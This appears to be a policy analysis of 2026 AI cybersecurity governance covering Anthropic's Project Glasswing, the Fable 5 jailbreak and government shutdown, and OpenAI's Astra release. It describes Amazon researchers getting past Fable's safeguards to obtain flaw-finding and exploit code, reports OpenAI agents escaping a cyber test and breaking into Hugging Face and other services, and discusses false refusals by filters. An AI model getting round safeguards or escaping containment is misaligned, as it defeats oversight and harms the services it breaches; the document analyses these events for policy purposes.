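According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

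In October Anthropic raised the total for April to July to at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Without a matching count of repairs, it is hard to tell how much safer these findings made anyone.

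Far more is known about open-source software, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks what happens to its findings there. These are the figures for 2 November, almost seven months after the launch:

| Stage | Findings in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
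| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |
| Users installed the fix | No count |

Maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws reported to them, or about one in eight. That is a poor result for a programme meant to get flaws fixed, though the ratio somewhat overstates the problem. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some of them describe flaws that aren't real. Many reports were also recent. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that about 10% of 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer by early September, so roughly half of the November total was probably less than two months old. But even if all 629 fixes had come from the 1,862 reports that the security firms had checked, about two-thirds of those reports would still have been waiting for a fix.

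Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has a lower count. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he found only 217 fixes in the detailed list that Anthropic publishes alongside its totals. Between September and November, Anthropic's headline figure rose by 208 fixes and the detailed list by 15. The list may be out of date, since Garrity traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the list marks as fixed. He calls 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings a "staggering failure", but the comparison is unfair because most of those findings are possible flaws that no outside firm has reviewed.

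Anthropic had said in May that the main obstacle was having too few people to check each finding, report it and write the fix. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Repairs went faster when companies fixed their own code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

That suggests Anthropic spent its money on the wrong stage. At launch it offered $25 in credits for every dollar it donated to open-source groups, although finding flaws was already becoming the easy part. In June it said it would gradually shift its support towards reporting and fixing them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a later fund for open-source security, but the fund's $35 million is also in credits. Credits help if the model writes good fixes, and many partners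 use it for that, but a volunteer still has to find time to review the fixes.

### Can outsiders believe the warning?

Anthropic measured the danger itself, and it benefits when people think its model is extraordinarily powerful. The security expert Bruce Schneier made this complaint in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

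AISI's tests partly address this. AISI is a government body with no commercial interest in the model, and it found that Mythos Preview got further through a simulated attack than any other model it had tested. But AISI measured how well the model attacks networks, while Schneier was writing about how well it finds flaws. Anthropic partly agrees with Schneier about finding flaws. It accepts that many public models can find large numbers of them, but claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them.

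Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. It tries to make up for the missing details by publishing a "hash" of each finding, a string of characters computed from the full description. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can compute the hash again and check that the text hasn't changed. This stops the company from inventing a finding afterwards, but it doesn't show that the finding is serious.

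The company's figures look weakest on severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings, according to Garrity. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They rejected 19 as not security flaws and rated the other six low severity.

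VulnCheck also argues that the danger isn't showing up, because attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because attackers did not have Mythos Preview and the project was meant to get flaws fixed before anyone could exploit them. The figure does suggest that most of these flaws were of little use to attackers, so the number of flaws fixed is a poor measure of the harm prevented.

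The critics are therefore right to distrust the totals, but this barely weakens the case for restricting the model. A few flaws like the one in Linux would justify caution, even if half of the "critical" findings turned out to be minor.

### Who got access

Anthropic also decided who could defend themselves with the model. All eleven original named partners are based in the United States. A small hospital or a foreign water company had no access, although attackers might find either easier to break into than Apple. Anthropic also wrote in its launch post that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, which probably didn't reassure countries outside that group.

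A partial reply is that repairs reach more people than access does. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who updates the browser is safer. But fixes to shared software don't protect a program that a hospital commissioned for itself. The wider benefit also depends on partners sharing what they learn. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that confidentiality agreements limited this sharing until Anthropic loosened them.

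In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and a successful attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, but it had reached only about 200 organisations.

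But each new member increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse access. In October Anthropic replaced its single list with three levels of access to its most capable models, and The Hacker News gives test results for two of these levels on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Ordinary users could not get the model to attempt any of 50 attack tasks. The safeguards still blocked 46 tasks for users with access for defensive work, but none for users with access for authorised break-in testing. For that last group, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Protection at that level depends on Anthropic vetting users well and noticing misuse. OpenAI later took a similar approach when it limited the full cyber capabilities of its Astra model to a small group of testers.

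### How much time the restriction bought

Attackers might not have needed Mythos Preview, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similarly large jump in cyber capability in the same month. But OpenAI can monitor its users and block them. The more serious deadline for defenders is the release of a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately.

AISI estimated that gap in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese models and looked for the earlier closed models that performed about as well:

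| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it was shrinking. The open models were also cheap to run. A full attempt at the 32-step network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek was much less capable on that network, but price would matter a lot once an open model could finish the attack.

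If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between early August and early November 2026. By the end of that period, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them. On those figures, the restriction gave well-staffed companies like Mozilla enough time to fix many flaws, but most volunteers needed longer.

AISI warns that its estimate does not predict when open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made. The gap could be longer this time. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer had planned to publish its weights at the end of July, beat GLM-5.2 in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart. But it was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models may have been newer than Mythos Preview, so the test doesn't show exactly how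 far Kimi K3 trailed Mythos Preview. In the same test, Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks.

Anthropic's own forecasts were vaguer. The News International's *Project Glasswing explained* reports that in April the company's head of security testing, Logan Graham, talked about preparing for such capabilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months". In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

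A restriction can be worthwhile even when the lead is short. Repairs that take months need to start as early as possible, and defenders who got the model at the same time as attackers would have had no head start. But the short lead is a good argument against a long restriction, because once an equally capable model is free to download, keeping Mythos Preview from ordinary defenders would harm them more than it would harm attackers.

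The work also has to continue after the first round of repairs, because newer models find flaws that older ones missed. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and said it was better at finding flaws.

### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI had tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February it published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention, much as Schneier later accused Anthropic. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August. Two graduate students released their own copy of the full model in August, so OpenAI's lead lasted about six months. OpenAI published the full model in November,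 when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

People might have misused the full GPT-2 model if they had got it in February, so the lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay was pointless. But defenders had little to do in those nine months. They could study how to detect machine-written text, but they had no list of faults to repair. Mythos Preview gave them thousands of specific flaws to fix, which makes the case for delay much stronger and lets observers check whether people used the time well. Anthropic also kept control of its model and could widen access or withdraw it, while OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back after publishing the weights.

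### The next stage

Anthropic never intended to keep such models from the public for long. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Later that month it released Claude Fable 5 to a much wider group of users, and the US government ordered the company to suspend access before the month ended.

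## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, taken offline by government order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of defenders in Project Glasswing. Three days later the US government restricted foreigners' access to both, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer.

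Fable was about as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public in April, so releasing it safely depended heavily on its safeguards. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that in Anthropic's tests the safeguards blocked every offensive task when nobody tried to evade them, and that more than 1,000 hours of deliberate attempts produced only a handful of successful jailbreaks. Anthropic warned at the launch that people would find more jailbreaks, because it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

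### Eighteen days of controls

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order that sets up voluntary government testing of advanced models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon tells the government that its researchers have got past Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign person's access, and Anthropic shuts both models down |
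| 26 June | Commerce allows a list of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

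The letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any "foreign person", including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

### What each side claims

Both sides accept that the bypass worked. Amazon's researchers had phrased their requests so that Fable found flaws in software, which its safeguards should have prevented. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Almost everything else is in dispute:

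| Question | US officials | Anthropic, or people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It opened the way to a "cyber weapon" | It exposed only routine abilities that weaker models also have |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, after hours of requests to fix the model or withdraw it | No, and the government gave it 90 minutes and no details |
| Had the government accepted the release? | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak could happen and went ahead anyway | The government knew the date and gave explicit approval |
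| Did a Chinese group have access? | Unnamed sources report a suspicion | Officials never raised it in the talks about the bypass |

Anthropic has published far more evidence than the government, though it is an interested party. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. All eight other models it lists, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the shutdown, mentioned only a few minor flaws that were already known. It did not mention the exploit code, which made the incident look slightly milder than it was.

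Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic chose her, but she was one of the few people outside the dispute who had seen the report.

The government never published a full rationale. Lutnick did not explain in his letter to Anthropic why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked him for the technical evaluations behind the restrictions. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what would lead him to lift the restrictions.

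### The government's best case

The strongest argument for acting starts from Anthropic's own statement in April that a model this powerful was too dangerous for general release. In June it released an equally powerful model to the public, relying on filters to block its dangerous capabilities. Within two days a competent team had got past a filter on the model, which by Anthropic's count had hundreds of millions of users. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the White House, found it "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could call such a failure "not serious" (New Kerala, 2026). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, argues more cautiously in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that if people could easily get round the safeguards, Fable might pose a risk large enough to justify intervention in any other industry.

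On this view, it hardly matters that weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had shown that a filter could fail, and the next person to use the technique might ask for something only Fable could do. Officials also could not count on detecting misuse in time to stop it.

Anthropic replied that the bypass reached only into the filters' "safety margin", the many probably harmless requests that it sets the filters to block because they are close to dangerous ones. It made this margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model. A bypass that reaches only into the margin does not get dangerous requests through the filters, although it comes closer to doing so.

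The bypass gave officials only weak evidence that the core protections were unsound. Anthropic's own testers had already found a few narrow jailbreaks, so outsiders would probably have found one in the first week even if those protections were sound. The evidence would have been much stronger if the same technique had obtained help that weaker models could not give. Nobody has publicly reported that, and Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability.

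Officials may have known more than they disclosed. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that makes such assessments. The letter came about a day after Jassy's call, which left very little time for a new evaluation. The government had already helped test the safeguards before the launch, but if those tests had worried officials, it is odd that they apparently did not object to the release.

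Officials also had an older grievance. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having links to China. Anthropic says it cut the company off quickly when asked. But Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

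That history may explain the limit on foreign access better than the bypass does. Such a limit makes sense if the government feared that foreign organisations would get hold of Mythos, but it is an odd response to a faulty filter, which an American criminal can exploit as easily as a foreign one.

Despite these doubts, a short suspension was defensible. Officials faced a new model, a proven failure and a company that seemed to them to be dismissing it, and a few days offline would have done little harm compared with a serious attack on banks or hospitals. But the controls lasted eighteen days, and the case for them weakened with each day after the first few. Anthropic had already claimed on 12 June that other public models could do the same things, and government testers could probably have checked that within days by giving those models the same tasks.

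### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence. Kessler told the committee that other departments must sign off on a licence application, but not on such a letter. The government could therefore act within hours, but nobody outside the Commerce Department had to check whether the rule fitted the problem.

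The order was badly targeted. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence in a set of countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet restricted people from every foreign country. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, because US law can treat giving them controlled technology as exporting it to their home country. As written, it barred a hospital in Britain from using Fable but let American attackers use it. When Anthropic switched the models off, American defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws also lost access.

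The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export, and people who use Fable through the internet never receive its weights or code. The department's rules also exclude merely potential access to technology. Sharing compiled software with a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export, even though someone could laboriously reverse-engineer the software. This weakens an argument the government could make, that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. A company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

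Several milder remedies would have suited the reported problem better. Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request to an older model while it investigated, or temporarily limited Fable to customers whose identity it had checked. The government could have asked for a three-day suspension ending with a test. Some officials say they first sought a voluntary withdrawal, and a person familiar with their thinking told Axios that a quick fix or pause by Anthropic would have prevented the order. People close to the company deny that it refused to help. Either way, the two sides had not agreed in advance on a partial step that Anthropic could take at short notice.

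Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blames haste and personality clashes for the government's use of a "blunt instrument" where it needed a more precise one. In the article, officials complained about Anthropic's attitude, and a person familiar with their thinking suggested that changing it might be enough to settle the matter. Anthropic was also suing the government over an earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the order, and no public evidence settles the question. A published test for imposing and lifting the controls would have made suspicion of a link easier to dismiss.

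Lutnick also imposed the controls "until further notice", whereas Japan's 2024 earthquake advisory was set to expire after a week unless something new happened. By 16 June talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer could have provided.

On 26 June the government chose something closer to a graduated response. Lutnick accepted that safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" and let them use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which is understandable because the government knew who would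 be using it. But Anthropic had been releasing Mythos to selected partners before the order, so this step mostly restored an arrangement that the order had interrupted.

### What the shutdown cost

Customers lost access to the model for almost three weeks, with at most a few hours' notice. Anthropic lost revenue and some of its reputation for reliability while preparing to go public. Nobody has published a figure for either loss.

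The damage abroad may last longer. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) collects reactions from European politicians who concluded they should not depend on technology that another government can shut off. If they turn to open-weight models instead, the US government will have less control over how people use advanced AI.

The order may also make companies less willing to report problems, because a tester who expects every narrow bypass to lead to a recall has a reason to report fewer of them. Amazon found a bypass and told both the developer and the government, as a safety researcher would want. Its report led to the worldwide shutdown of a product Amazon had invested in, and some employees joked that their company had "snitched". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might now be less open with the government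 about their models.

### The price of the new filter

To end the controls, Anthropic worked with the government to train another classifier. It blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how much more often.

Harmful requests are so rare that a filter with a low rate of false refusals can still block many harmless requests for each attack it stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers send Fable 10 million requests and that attackers use the technique in 100 of them. A filter that catches 99% stops 99 attempts. If it also wrongly blocks one harmless request in 200, it blocks about 50,000 of them, or roughly 500 for each attempt it stops. That could still be worthwhile if each attempt might have brought down a power grid, but not if the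 attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

When the filter blocks a request to Fable, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic's own evidence, is among the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the filter therefore prevents almost no harm. It is worth having mainly if the government was right and the technique would have worked on more dangerous requests as well.

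The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so the filter could be far less effective against attackers in general. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable still has the underlying ability and that a filter tuned to one technique does nothing about techniques nobody has found yet. The settlement resembles the vaccine that students preferred because it gave complete protection against one of two strains.

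Defenders bear much of the burden of false refusals, since finding a flaw to fix it looks almost the same as finding it to attack. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that security professionals had complained about refusals even before the new filter. Fable also blocks penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. Anthropic accepts that this is ordinary professional work and says it will block it until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users. A security team that runs into too many refusals may move to a model with weaker safeguards, and false refusals would then leave it with a worse tool without making anyone safer.

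Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both sets "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led to the order. The new filter may have done more to help both sides end the dispute than to improve protection.

### Scoring a bypass

The trouble in June arose partly because there was no agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the published draft, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. They may raise the rating if the total seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

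A publicly shared prompt that switched off the safeguards for many kinds of attack would rate CJS-4. An example of a common database attack that anyone can find in a tutorial would rate CJS-0.

Anthropic has not published a rating for Amazon's technique. The last column here is an estimate from the reported facts:

| Criterion | What it measures | Reported facts | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
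| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker public models did the same things | None or very low |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | Several flaws found, and one demonstration | Low, though outsiders know little |
| Ease of use | How little skill and effort an attack would then take | The requests looked ordinary, but the flaws were minor | Uncertain |
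| Discoverability | How easily others could find or obtain the technique | Amazon found it within two days of the release | Medium |

The technique would probably rate near the bottom of the scale, which supports Anthropic's view that a recall was out of proportion. But Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, and the first criterion repeats the argument it made to the government on 12 June. The argument is good, but outsiders should want someone other than the developer to score the technique.

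Adding the scores is also questionable. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they didn't already have does no harm, yet it would still get points for being easy to find. Multiplying would fit better, as in the formula by Murray and colleagues for harm per year, where a zero for any factor makes the product zero.

The bigger weakness is that the scale mostly rates what a jailbreak has been shown to do, while officials feared what it might do next. Assessors can raise a rating to account for that risk, but the draft gives little guidance on when to do so. They could test for it directly by trying the technique on a few much more dangerous requests before scoring its breadth.

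Capability gain also depends on when a jailbreak is assessed. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before then would have been extremely valuable to an attacker, but today it would score zero because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. Scoring this way is sensible for a single finding, but it brings back the baseline problem that Koessler and her colleagues raised, because assessors will score the same behaviour lower each year as public models improve.

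Still, the scale would have let both sides check something specific on 12 June, by running the same tasks on other models before arguing about whether the bypass was "serious".

### Testing before release

Trump had signed an order on government testing a week before the launch. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary scheme. The NSA's director uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and choose those partners together with officials. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, although some summaries say they come before general release. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some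 in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under export law. Officials accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the order, but agencies had until August to design the scheme, so the company had little to follow. Anthropic says it had told the government about the release and worked with it to test the safeguards.

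Since then the scheme has become less voluntary in practice. On 30 June Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to models, and their safeguards, that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for the tests. In July Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on releases and that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process set out in the order. One person familiar with the June decision had already called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI went through government reviews of one of its models that month and called them unsustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

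A licensing system could be an improvement if it had published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and transparent process. The informal system has few of these protections. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, criticised it as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". It is also becoming less transparent. The order keeps the government's benchmarks classified, and the Center for AI Safety reports that, days after Trump signed it, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

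Earlier testing might not have prevented the June dispute. Government testers, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had attacked Fable's safeguards before the launch, and Amazon still found a new way past them within two days. The order provides for access before a release but does not cover bypasses found afterwards. To handle these, the government and the developers would need to agree on who checks a reported bypass, how quickly, and which requests the developer blocks in the meantime.

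## OpenAI's Astra, from "cannot rule out" to a restricted release

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had treated as "High" in cybersecurity. It applied that level as a precaution, as it had for biology in 2025. Six months later, tests of an unreleased model called Astra raised the possibility that it had reached the next level, "Critical". OpenAI restricted work on Astra at once, announced 25 days later that the model had reached that level, and began releasing it two days after the announcement.

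| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Remedy | Main cost | Could OpenAI reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex might be High | Safeguards for that level | Probably some harmless requests refused | Yes |
| 7 August | Early tests could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Stricter security, a pause on work that did not meet it, outside testing | Delayed research and a later release | Yes, except for the lost time |
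| 1 September | Further tests showed that Astra was Critical | Safeguards against misuse and against the model's own unauthorised actions | Extra computing power and interrupted work for users | Yes |
| 3 September | The same, plus tests of the safeguards | General release without the advanced cyber functions | Many defenders had to wait for the full tools | Partly, since it could restrict access again but not undo any harm |

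### The warning of 7 August

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and published this conclusion the next day. It based the conclusion on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and write working attacks for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Hardened systems have added protections beyond the usual ones.

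OpenAI did several things at once:

- It tightened security around Astra, with isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the weights.
- It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.
- It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests, so that staff could interrupt risky actions.
- It arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

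OpenAI paused only the work that broke the new rules, so each team could start again once it complied. A complete halt would also have stopped the tests OpenAI needed to find out how dangerous Astra was.

OpenAI described the cost and delay to its research as "great" but gave no total. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

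OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had good reason to do so after the dispute over Fable in June.

### The two-week pause

OpenAI announced a separate pause on 18 August. In July, its agents had escaped from a cyber test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services. Astra was not one of the models involved.

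OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives both the break-in and the Astra warning as reasons for slowing down. In September, OpenAI linked the two-week pause specifically to the break-in. The pause therefore shows little about how OpenAI would have responded to the evaluation alone.

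OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and expand its monitoring. It also adopted a rule that the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

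This rule requires staff to act while they are still uncertain. That makes sense because stopping one training job for an hour does little harm compared with a possible break-in. OpenAI could not sensibly apply the same rule to a whole model, because few people could prove within 30 minutes that a model was safe.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. Its framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI restarted the run after putting new security requirements in place, and outsiders had to take its word that these were sufficient.

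### How OpenAI settled the question

The September decision rested on much stronger evidence than the August warning did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks.

OpenAI suspected that this perfect score was partly due to memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. These are better evidence of its ability than the perfect score, because Astra could not have remembered them.

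OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for several other tests, two of which Irregular, an outside security company, ran:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking through software of the kind used to contain AI models | 1 of 22 targets | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code, in up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
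| Irregular: long attack tasks, average success rate | 27% | 59% |

OpenAI's experts also gave Astra two real targets, a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the work but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. On the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

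Someone who wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that two targets are not "many". Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in the test set. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was no better than Sol at evading detection, at 52%.

OpenAI was still right to apply the label. Testers can only establish the minimum a model can do, and Astra had already broken into two widely used, well-defended products with almost no human help. Waiting for it to break into more products would have made the decision easier to defend but no more useful.

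Testers could also settle this question much faster than the one about Opus 4 and biological weapons. An attack on a browser either works or fails, and they can try it on the real browser without harming anyone. The results of the biology trial came out nine months after the model's release.

### Were 25 days enough?

The 25 days between the warning and the decision were long enough to measure the danger. Astra ran for at most about 53 hours in total during the expert tests, so OpenAI probably spent more of the delay preparing safeguards than finding out what the model could do.

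OpenAI also handled the uncertainty well. It applied strict controls on the first day, when it knew only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and kept the model from the public while it gathered evidence. If the warning had proved false, OpenAI would have lost some time and could have relaxed the controls. If OpenAI had waited until 1 September, staff would have spent almost four weeks working with a Critical model under weaker security.

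There was much less time to test the safeguards. On 1 September OpenAI was still running a new round of attacks on them. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests for deception, had three days with a nearly finished version and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. The UK's AISI could not finish testing how well people could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent.

Extending the delay by a few more weeks would have cost OpenAI revenue and kept a better model from its customers, but it might have given outside testers time to finish before the release. The case for extending it was fairly strong, because OpenAI now knew that the danger was real and was unsure only about the remedy.

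### Why OpenAI thought its safeguards were enough

OpenAI began the release on 3 September. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version would help with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but not write attacks. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak programme.

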